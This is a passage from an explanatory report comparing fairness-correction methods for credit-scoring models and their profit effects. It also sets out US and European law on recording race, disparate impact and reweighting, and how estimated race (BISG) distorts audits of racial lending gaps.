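Some of Alcarva's figures are inconsistent. The uncorrected regression has a 5.7-point gap in approval rates and a ratio of 0.67, which implies approval rates of about 12% and 17%. A model that approved so few people when 85% would repay could be right at most about a third of the time, but the regression's reported accuracy is 78.5%.

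The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.162. This is worse than the 0.129 that would result from giving every applicant a risk of 15.2%. Alcarva also states that the model did not use group membership, yet discusses a coefficient for it. The direction of the result agrees with other experiments, but the exact size of the gain deserves little weight.

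*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) compared 12 methods on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank and on the German credit data. The protected group was applicants under 25. Only 5.7% of the Romanian borrowers defaulted, so a model could be 94% accurate by approving everyone. Moldovan therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good payers and the share of defaulters that the model classifies correctly. A model that approves everyone scores 0.5 on this measure.

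On the Romanian loans, reweighting a logistic regression raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.18 to 0.82 and lowered balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.764. The published gaps and ratios imply that the approval rate rose from about 13% to 57% for young applicants and fell from about 72% to 70% for everyone else. Young applicants made up only 4% of the file, so the weights could change their results greatly with little effect on others. The test set contained only about 130 of them, so the estimates for this group are rough.

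On the German data, the ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.76, short of the benchmark. Moldovan warns that results on this dataset of 1,000 people are very volatile.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested three kinds of model on four credit data sets and on US income data. They compared reweighting with uniform and preferential sampling, two methods from Kamiran and Calders that duplicate some people's records and drop others. They accepted any disparate impact ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. On two of the credit data sets, every model met that standard without correction. The table gives the ratios for the other two. One covers Taiwanese credit card customers, with sex as the protected attribute, and the other covers US home equity credit lines, split by length of credit history.

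| Data and model | No correction | Reweighting | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Taiwan, random forest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Taiwan, boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Home equity, logistic regression | 1.78 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Home equity, random forest | 1.67 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

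Reweighting brought two of the six ratios into the accepted range, and preferential sampling brought five. In the home equity data, the group with short credit histories, which Cavus and Yardimci treated as disadvantaged, got the favourable prediction more often than the other group. Reweighting reduced that advantage because it removes the statistical link between group and outcome, whichever group the link favours.

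The random forest's ratio on the Taiwanese data fell slightly after reweighting. Its trees may have fitted each borrower too closely for the weights to matter, although the weights strongly affected the forest on the home equity data.

The table does not show the gap in approvals between women and men who were good payers. In the logistic regression on Taiwanese data, women who were good payers were 36% more likely to be approved than their male counterparts after preferential sampling, and 9% less likely after reweighting. A lender that cares most about equal opportunity would therefore prefer reweighting in this case, although it leaves a larger gap in overall approvals.

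### How hard it is to reverse a refusal

Cavus and Yardimci also looked at what refused applicants would have to change to get approved. For each applicant, they searched for a similar application that the model would accept, keeping the protected attribute the same. An applicant might need to pay off a credit card, for example, or wait until an old late payment matters less. The distance between the two applications is an estimate of the effort required.

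They compared this distance between groups for up to 50 refused applicants per group in each test. Without correction, the distance for disadvantaged applicants was on average 0.0076 greater, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting widened the gap to 0.0121 and uniform sampling to 0.0125. The differences between the methods were statistically significant for distance, but not for the number of features to change or for how far the new application cleared the cutoff.

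The practical effect is small. The distance is the average change across all features, so with 20 features the extra 0.0045 amounts to about a tenth of the largest possible change in one feature. Cavus and Yardimci suggest, but did not test, that reweighting moves the cutoff towards kinds of application that few disadvantaged people have. Their result still shows that a lender can narrow the approval gap while refused members of the disadvantaged group end up further from approval, relative to other refused applicants, than before.

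### Rival methods

The two main alternatives to reweighting are adversarial training and threshold adjustment. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict an applicant's group from the credit model's output, and the credit model is penalized when the prediction is correct. Threshold adjustment changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. One version, reject option classification, approves applicants near the cutoff if they belong to the disadvantaged group and rejects them if they don't.

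Moldovan's benchmark puts these methods on the same data. The table shows results for the Romanian loans.

| Method | Disparate impact ratio | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.18 | 0.776 |
| Reweighting | 0.82 | 0.764 |
| Reject option classification | 0.98 | 0.714 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.645 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.85 | 0.578 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.96 | 0.507 |

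The last two methods alter borrowers' recorded features to hide which group they belong to, but in this test they also hid most of the information about risk. The disparate impact remover has a nearly perfect ratio because its model treats almost everyone alike.

Of the 12 methods, reweighting preserved balanced accuracy best, but it only just passed the benchmark. On the German data, reject option classification had a better ratio than reweighting (0.94 compared with 0.76) and slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.711 compared with 0.704). But it requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision, whereas reweighting and adversarial training use group membership only during training.

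In Alcarva's experiment, adversarial training reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, and reject option classification reached a ratio of 0.81. But Alcarva applied each method to a different model, using boosted trees for adversarial training, a neural network for reject option classification and logistic regression for reweighting. The higher AUC of adversarial training may come from the boosted trees being a stronger model.

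A model can also score well on fairness by giving everyone the same prediction. *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problem* (Giang, Doan and Le Quy, 2024) tested six methods, not including reweighting, on six credit data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. On data from the lender Home Credit, where about 6% of customers had payment difficulties, several models had an accuracy of 94% and no gap between men and women on any of the main measures. These models predicted the same outcome for every customer, so their balanced accuracy was 0.5.

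AdaFair, the strongest method in that benchmark, is related to reweighting. It trains a series of simple models and adjusts each person's weight as it goes, partly according to how unfair the series has been so far. On the Taiwanese credit card data, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.639 and a gap between the sexes of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.613 and 3.1 points for an ordinary decision tree. Giang and colleagues call AdaFair's results outstanding on five of the six data sets, but its balanced accuracy was 0.5 on two of those five.

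Newer methods can handle many classes and groups directly. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) train a model to minimize the average error across groups plus a penalty on the differences between the groups' errors. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the size of the penalty. This approach suits a lender that wants similar error rates across races.

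Dentcheva and Tian tested the method on US census data about income and race, comparing racial groups' chances of a correct favourable prediction. The ratio between these chances was 0.74 for an ordinary model and 0.88 for theirs, which also predicted income slightly better. When they deliberately gave a fifth of the people in the training data the wrong race, the ratio was still 0.87. This matters for lenders that have to estimate race.

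Models trained on people in California to predict public health insurance, with five racial groups, were also tested in eight states. The average ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.82, but the new method predicted insurance less well than its rivals in Texas, Florida and Georgia. These tests did not include reweighting or loan data, and no result yet shows whether the newer methods would beat reweighting on credit grades.

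The choice of method may also depend on who controls the model. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), reweighting and adversarial training need direct access to the training process, which many companies lack because a vendor trains the model on its own schedule. A lender that buys its scores from another company can therefore adjust only the decisions it bases on them.

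### Profits

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured profit most thoroughly. They compared eight methods on seven data sets of between 1,000 and 307,511 loans, with age under 25 as the protected attribute. They applied reweighting to four kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and compared the results with uncorrected versions of the same models. The table gives the average changes for six of the methods.

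| Method | Profit | AUC | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −23.0% | −3.2% | −66.0% |
| Reject option classification | −30.7% | −8.6% | −74.8% |
| Adversarial training | −13.9% | −0.2% | −9.4% |
| Disparate impact remover | −10.6% | +0.8% | −5.3% |
| Prejudice remover | −4.3% | +0.4% | −11.5% |
| Equalized odds adjustment | −59.7% | −16.2% | −25.8% |

The prejudice remover adds a penalty to training when predictions depend on the protected attribute. The two methods missing from the table widened the gap in approvals. Among approved applicants, reweighting also widened the gap between groups in repayment rate by 38%, as expected from the conflict between demographic parity and predictive parity.

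Kozodoi and colleagues recommend the prejudice remover for lenders that can replace their model and reject option classification for those that cannot. But reweighting closed about 2.9% of the gap in approvals for each percentage point of lost profit, compared with about 2.7% for the prejudice remover. The two methods differ mainly in how much of the gap they close. A lender that wants only a small improvement could apply weaker weights, for example by moving each weight halfway towards 1, although Kozodoi and colleagues did not test this.

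A change in AUC is a poor guide to the change in profit. The disparate impact remover raised AUC slightly but lowered profit by more than a tenth. AUC depends on how the model ranks borrowers against each other, while profit depends on which borrowers fall on each side of the cutoff.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the weights to resample the training data, which discards information that direct weighting would have kept. This may explain part of the 23% loss.

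In Moldovan's benchmark, reweighting hardly affected profit, which fell from 0.321 to 0.319 on the Romanian loans and rose from 0.157 to 0.160 on the German data. Moldovan assumed that a repaid loan earns 34% of the amount lent and that a default loses 90% of it.

The published figures match earnings per euro lent, which leave out the interest a lender loses by refusing good payers. A perfect lender would earn at most 0.943 × 0.34, or 0.321, for each euro that applicants requested. The uncorrected model made many mistakes, so it could equal that figure only if the calculation ignored refused applicants.

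On that reading, the share of approved Romanian borrowers who defaulted rose from about 1.5% to 1.7% after reweighting. Reweighting also led to extra defaults in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation. Earnings per euro requested in the Romanian data fell by about 2%, from roughly 0.225 to 0.221. But defaults were so rare that approving everyone would have earned 0.269 per euro requested, more than either model. Both models refused many applicants who would have been profitable, so we can learn little from this comparison about a lender that sets its cutoff to maximize profit.

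In Kozodoi and colleagues' calculation, a default costs a lender about as much as wrongly refusing a good payer. With Moldovan's assumptions, it costs nearly three times as much. Kozodoi and colleagues set the cost of refusing a good payer at the interest the lender would have earned, about 27% of the loan. They assumed that 55% of defaults cost nothing in the end, 10% cost the whole loan, and losses on the rest are spread evenly in between, for an average loss of 27.5%. A lender would need its own figures to predict how reweighting would affect its profit.

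Kozodoi and colleagues also looked across all the methods for the most profitable model at each level of fairness. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between the age groups in two error rates, the share of defaulters approved and the share of good payers refused. Keeping this measure below 20 percentage points reduced profit by 4.9% on average, or less than one cent per euro lent. Reducing it to zero lowered profit by more than 35%. They picked these models by their results on the test data, so a lender that had to choose without those results would probably lose more profit.

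## What US and European law lets lenders record and use

Most experiments on loan data use age or sex because lenders' files rarely record race. In the United States, race is missing mainly because of the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B, which has one rule on what a lender may ask and another on how it may use the answers.

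### When a lender may ask about race

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids a lender to ask about the race of an applicant, or of anyone else, in connection with a credit transaction. Not knowing an applicant's race makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but it also prevents the lender from computing the weights.

Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders must ask about race when the applicant's home secures the loan, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally requires them to report the answers to the government. A lender may also collect race under a court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency, so a lender that settles a discrimination case may have better data on race than its competitors.

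Small-business loans will be the next exception. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a rule published on May 1, 2026 applies to lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100 in the 2023 version. It excludes farm loans, merchant cash advances and loans of $1,000 or less, and covers only businesses with revenue up to $1 million. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* adds that the CFPB dropped the detailed racial subcategories and no longer automatically treats a low response rate as a sign that the lender discouraged answers.

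Collection starts on January 1, 2028, and the first reports are due by June 1, 2029. Smaller lenders may collect the same data if they follow the same rules. But the rule concerns business owners, so it will add nothing to files on personal loans, car loans or credit cards.

Any lender may ask applicants about race for a self-test, a study of its own compliance with the Act. It must tell them why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal. If it will guess an applicant's race from appearance or surname when they decline, it must disclose that.

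The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* keeps the results of a lender's self-test from regulators and applicants in cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test must produce information that the loan files don't contain, so a survey of applicants can qualify but a statistical analysis of existing files cannot. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must correct it, for example by changing its policies and offering credit to people it wrongly refused.

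A lender that collects race data through a self-test must design and use the test specifically to check its compliance. For reweighting, computing the next model's weights from that data is a different use. The lender could argue that the new model corrects a violation the test found, but that would be a risky basis for a whole credit model.

### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of race or another protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group, even if the lender did not intend it. Such a practice could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft might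 exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income predicted repayment.

The condition about less harmful means gave lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used automated debiasing tools to build alternatives to some lenders' credit scoring models. The alternatives appeared to reduce gaps between groups while predicting about as well as the originals.

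The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, states that the Act does not cover disparate impact and deletes the passage on less harmful means.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase that describes a result whatever the motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the original test in 1977, but the CFPB considers these too weak to outweigh the text.

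The CFPB also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to take race into account when they set policies and deters them from trying new ones. It adds that balancing outcomes by race could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The strongest legal objection relies on another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one on real estate transactions. Its wording is close to the credit law's, and neither has a phrase about results, but the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 case that the section covers disparate impact.

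The CFPB replies that the housing section is next to an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law forbade only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, all concern intentional discrimination. This is a reasonable distinction, but the Court explained its reading of the housing section only briefly, which gives neither side much support.

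Opponents also point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets punitive damages partly by how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that intent comes in degrees. Two federal appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that the Act covers disparate impact. Two others found that it does, with little analysis. The Supreme Court vacated one of those two decisions on other grounds.

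The main practical objection is that intent is very hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB says a neutral policy is still illegal if the lender adopts it as a cover for discrimination. That does not help an applicant refused by a model trained on prejudiced loan officers' decisions, if nobody at the lender meant the model to discriminate. The CFPB says Congress chose not to cover such cases.

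Some supporters of the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The rule may also narrow what counts as a self-test. A self-test has to check compliance with the Act, so if the Act does not cover disparate impact, a survey meant only to measure the racial gap produced by a neutral model may not qualify. A lender could reply that a large gap may indicate hidden disparate treatment, but the CFPB left the courts to decide what statistical evidence can prove.

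### The lawsuits

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB over its Regulation B final rule in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's powers, that the CFPB skipped required procedures, and that the rule is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed.

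Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. It also challenges new limits on special purpose credit programs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Under these programs, lenders can offer credit to groups that their usual standards would probably exclude, and may ask about race to check eligibility. Neither court appeared to have ruled by early December 2026.

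In the meantime, the Act gives some protection to lenders that follow the rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

### Laws that still cover disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, and the CFPB cannot change the Supreme Court's reading of it. The Act's definition of a home loan includes loans to improve or repair a home, so an online lender's personal loans for new roofs may face a stricter standard than its loans for weddings.

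State law may matter more for other consumer loans. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts, California, New York, Illinois and ten other states said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains illegal under civil rights laws and that federal agencies cannot rewrite those laws. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it shows that these states intend to enforce existing ones. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general had already announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included disparate impact from its automated underwriting.

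State law also makes self-tests riskier. The federal privilege does not apply in a case brought solely under a state's fair lending law, so the state may be able to obtain the results. If a lender surveyed its applicants, found a large racial gap and did nothing, those results could be the state's best evidence against it.

### Whether race-based weights are disparate treatment

Disparate treatment remains illegal, so a lender cannot use race to grade an applicant. Whether the law allows reweighting is less clear, because reweighting uses race only in training.

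The legal argument for the weights starts with Regulation B, which lets a lender consider any information it holds as long as it does not use it to discriminate against an applicant. The weights apply to past borrowers, and the finished model gives two new applicants with identical files the same grade, whatever their race.

The argument against reweighting is that the lender chooses the weights by race in order to change the results by race. A new applicant's grade then depends partly on the race of the past borrowers who resemble her. And because the total number of each grade is fixed, raising one group's grades lowers the other's. Some commenters defended disparate impact by saying lending, unlike university admissions, does not make applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Lenders that use these weights would find that defence harder to make.

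Before the US Supreme Court ended race-based university admissions in 2023, legal scholars disagreed about whether removing racial bias from an algorithm could itself be discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) summarises their positions. Pauline Kim argued that some ways of removing bias do not discriminate and so need no special justification. Jason Bent thought that methods that use race need the same justification as affirmative action. Sandra Mayson warned that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination.

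The 2023 ruling makes Bent's position much more demanding for lenders. The Court faulted the admissions programs for lacking measurable objectives and a meaningful end point, and for using race negatively. Reweighting does fairly well on objectives and an end point, since its target is a number and every weight would equal 1 if the groups' grades matched, ending the correction. It does worse on the negative use of race because of the fixed totals, and the Court also rejected racial balancing as a goal in itself. However, the ruling concerned universities, and courts have not settled how far it applies to private lenders.

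The CFPB's new commentary poses a more direct risk because it forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies for race if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. If the model does not use race, the weights can work only through inputs that partly reveal it, so an opponent could argue that the lender had turned income or length of credit history into a proxy. The lender could reply that it chose those inputs because they predict repayment, and that no applicant's race affected her grade.

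The reply is stronger when the lender can show that its labels are biased, because it can then present the weights as correcting its own records. A lender that reweights accurate repayment records is deliberately moving credit between groups, which looks much more like the balancing that the CFPB objects to.

Fagan's article suggests a less risky approach, although it deals with proxies, not weights. Suppose a bank predicts default from two facts, whether an applicant has changed her last name and how many joint accounts she holds. If both lose all predictive power once the bank adds marital status to the model, they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan proposes that lenders drop such proxies when they can do so without losing accuracy, and that lawmakers could cap the total power of the proxies that remain.

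Under this approach, a lender could train several models without race and choose the one with the weakest proxies for race among those that predict equally well. The lender would use race only to measure the proxies. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy meant to diversify its intake, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The ruling gives some support to neutral criteria chosen with diversity in mind. But in its rule, the CFPB criticises even decisions that lenders make because of racial outcomes, so choosing a model for its smaller racial gap would still carry some risk.

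### Keeping race away from the people who lend

A lender could reduce the temptation to misuse data on race by keeping it from its decision makers. The simplest way is to ask borrowers their race after the decision, make the answer voluntary and store it separately. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

In the file of 800 White and 200 Black borrowers with three grades, suppose half the White borrowers answer a question about their race, along with 60% of the Black borrowers with a high grade and 40% of the other Black borrowers. A third of the Black borrowers who answered have a high grade, compared with a quarter of all Black borrowers in the file. The weight for Black borrowers with a high grade is then 1.4 instead of 1.8, so the correction is too small.

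Another option is a custodian, a separate body that holds the race data. The lender would send it each borrower's identity and grade, and the custodian would count the borrowers in each cell and compute the weights. But it could not safely send back each borrower's weight, because the weight and grade together can reveal race. In the same file, a borrower with a high grade and a weight of 1.8 must be Black, and one with a weight of 0.9 must be White. The weights would hide race only in the middle grade, where they are all 1.

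The custodian would therefore have to train the model itself. Sending the lender only the totals it needs for each training step is not safe either. A logistic regression with 50 inputs needs about 50 totals per step, and each total gives the lender an equation in which the borrowers' races are the unknowns. With 1,000 borrowers, 20 steps could in principle give the lender enough equations to work out everyone's race. The custodian can prevent this by adding random noise to the totals or returning only the finished model.

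Encrypted computation removes the need to trust any single custodian with the data. Suppose a 1 stands for a Black borrower and a 0 for a White one. Each borrower's device splits that number into two random numbers that add up to it, so a 1 might become 738 and −737. It sends one to the lender and the other to an outside body, and neither side can work out the borrower's race from its number alone. To count the Black borrowers with a high grade, each side adds up its numbers for everyone with that grade, and the two totals sum to the count, here 50. Training a whole model this way is possible but slower, and the two sides must not show each other their individual numbers.

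The closest example in US lending is the firewall in the small-business rule, which keeps the people who decide on loans from seeing the answers about race, as the National Law Review reports. The firewall separates staff within one company, so the lender still holds the data. Outside lending, employers in Boston have pooled encrypted pay data by sex and race to measure pay gaps.

No comparable scheme seems to exist for US consumer loans, and most lenders would be unable to supply one with data on race because they are banned from asking for it. An independent body could ask borrowers itself, since the ban applies to creditors. But if a lender commissioned the survey, a regulator might treat the lender as having asked.

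### Europe's exception for correcting bias

European law restricts data on race mainly to protect privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, though an applicant who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so a race estimate based on surname and address, like the one in Alcarva's experiment with a Southern European lender, would probably need an exception too.

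EU discrimination law is now closer to the old Regulation B than US law is. A 2000 directive on racial equality covers goods and services available to the public. It forbids neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they have a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lender can therefore be liable for a racial gap even though privacy law makes that gap hard to measure.

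The AI Act of 2024 partly addresses this problem. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to look for biases in the training data and take steps to correct them. Article 10(5) lets developers process sensitive data, including race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
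- The developer limits who can see the data, protects them with strong security and restricts their reuse.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

Computing weights by race and grade appears to fit the words "detect and correct", so European law seems more open to reweighting than Regulation B. But because others may not access the race data, a European lender would find it difficult to use an outside custodian and would probably have to keep the data in a separate unit of its own. The exception does not make the resulting model lawful under equality law. The 2000 directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but whether a private lender can rely on that permission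 depends on national law.

Article 10(5) covers only a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, so a lender that buys its scores from a vendor cannot rely on it. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, and extending the Article 10(5) exception to companies that use AI systems built by others. A lender should check which version is in force before it collects data on race.

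## Auditing for racial gaps when race must be estimated

US law keeps most lenders from asking about race, so anyone auditing car loans, credit cards or personal loans for racial gaps usually has to estimate it. The usual method is BISG, which Coots and colleagues used in their audit. It gives each applicant a probability of belonging to each racial group. Even when these probabilities are good, the gap an auditor computes from them can be far too small or far too large.

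### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG combines two sets of US census figures: the racial mix of people with each surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in each area. For each group, it multiplies the two:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

The total is the sum of these products over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

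Suppose everyone is either Black or White, and that 45% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 55% are White. Her neighbourhood holds 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its White residents. The products are 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009 for Black and 0.55 × 0.005 = 0.00275 for White, so the probability that she is Black is 0.009 / 0.01175, or 77%. If the two neighbourhood shares were swapped, the probability would be 17%.

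The formula assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. If we know that someone is White, learning that her name is Smith should not help us predict where she lives. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this assumption can fail when racial categories are broad. Among Asian Americans, people named Gupta are more likely than others to live in the eastern United States. The assumption can also fail because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

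BISG also assumes that the census describes the people under study, but a lender's applicants are not a cross-section of the country. If Black people were twice as likely as White people to apply to this lender, the 77% should be 87%. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to use the racial mix of their own population where they know it, but a lender that cannot ask about race rarely knows its applicants' racial mix.

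A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names. It multiplies each product by the share of the group that has the applicant's first name. It also assumes that, within each race, first names are independent of surname and area. If her first name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the 77% estimate falls to 62%.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. They assigned each voter to the most likely racial group. The percentages below come from their counts.

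| Group | Members who got the right label | People with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Black | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Asian | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| Other | 13.4% | 20.0% |

The labels were right for 81% of voters, compared with 67% if everyone had been labelled White. About a third of Black voters were mislabelled as White, and 7% of White voters were mislabelled as Black.

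More precise addresses help only a little. On a million North Carolina voters, McCartan and colleagues found that BISG without first names picked the right group for 76% of voters using only their county and 80% using their census block. The method also doesn't need the census surname tables. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group, and did as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina.

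### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the US Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers, as part of a $98 million settlement. Dealers who arranged Ally's loans could mark up the interest rate, and the regulators said minority borrowers had paid more as a result. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the CFPB estimated it using BISG. By 2016, similar cases had followed against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota.

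Car lenders attacked the method at once. The CFPB defended it in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (CFPB, 2014). The agency had tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race, and found high correlations between the estimates and the reported race, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, Baines and Courchane could not reproduce the estimates from the CFPB's published code. They also found that BISG overstated racial gaps in mortgage data.

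Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the CFPB's work "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report. In 2018 Congress overturned the agency's guidance on loans arranged by car dealers.

The CFPB's correlations could not settle the dispute. They describe how well BISG identifies individuals' race, but Ally paid because of a gap between groups. BISG's individual predictions and its estimate of that gap can each be accurate when the other is not.

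### How estimated race shrinks a gap

Auditors have two common ways to estimate a racial gap from probabilities of race. Labelling assigns each applicant to her most likely group and treats that assignment as true. Probability weighting counts an applicant who is 77% likely to be Black as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a White one. Auditors use these fractions only to measure the gap, and they are separate from the weights that reweighting puts on training data.

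Take labelling first, at a lender that approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants. Of the applicants labelled Black, 75% are Black, and of those labelled White, 5% are Black. If the errors have nothing to do with approval, the rates the auditor sees are:

- Labelled Black: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%
- Labelled White: 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 80% = 79%

The measured gap is 14 points, while the true gap is 20. The measured disparate impact ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.75, so a lender that fails the four-fifths benchmark appears to pass it.

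The size of the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

measured gap = true gap × (Black share of those labelled Black − Black share of those labelled White)

Here the difference in shares is 0.70. Among the Black and White voters in North Carolina it was about 0.66, which would make a true gap of 20 points appear as 13. An auditor who knew the difference could divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap, but voters' error rates may not hold for a lender's applicants, and this correction fails if the errors are related to approval.

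Probability weighting can shrink the gap even more. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from one neighbourhood. Of these, 100 have surname A, of whom 80 are Black, and 100 have surname B, of whom 20 are Black. The lender again approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants, whatever their surname, so it approves 64 people with surname A and 76 with surname B.

Labelling treats everyone with surname A as Black and everyone with surname B as White, which gives a gap of 12 points. Probability weighting gives Black applicants an approval rate of 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 76% = 66.4% and White applicants a rate of 73.6%, a gap of only 7.2 points. This is because it assigns the same approval rate to everyone with the same surname, so it misses any difference between Black and White applicants who share a surname.

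Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the error exactly. For each group:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval) / (group's share of applicants)

The covariance is computed among people with the same surname and area. It is negative if members of the group are approved less often than the others. In the two-surname file it is −0.032 for Black applicants, who make up half the file, so their estimated approval rate is 6.4 percentage points too high, while the estimate for White applicants is 6.4 points too low.

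Probability weighting therefore understates the gap if the lender approves Black applicants less often than White applicants with the same surname and area. It overstates the gap if the lender approves Black applicants more often, and is exact if the two rates are equal. It would always be exact if the race estimate used every input to the lender's model, but the census has no credit records to supply those inputs.

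### How errors tied to income enlarge a gap

The shrinkage rule for labelling fails when mislabelled people differ from the rest of their group. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, which has 70 White and 30 Black residents, and refuses everyone in the poor one, which has 30 White and 70 Black residents.

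The true approval rates are 70% for White people and 30% for Black people, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor uses neighbourhood to estimate race, labelling everyone in the rich neighbourhood White and everyone in the poor one Black, the measured gap is 100 points. The gap is inflated because the 30 Black people labelled White are the ones with high incomes and loans, and the 30 White people labelled Black are the ones without. Probability weighting gives the correct gap here because race makes no difference to approval within either neighbourhood.

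Chen and colleagues proved that labelling overstates the gap if all of the following are true, and at least one of the differences is more than zero:

- Among people labelled White, the lender approves Black applicants at least as often as White ones.
- Among people labelled Black, it approves White applicants no more often than Black ones.
- It approves White applicants labelled White at least as often as other White applicants.
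- It approves Black applicants labelled Black no more often than other Black applicants.

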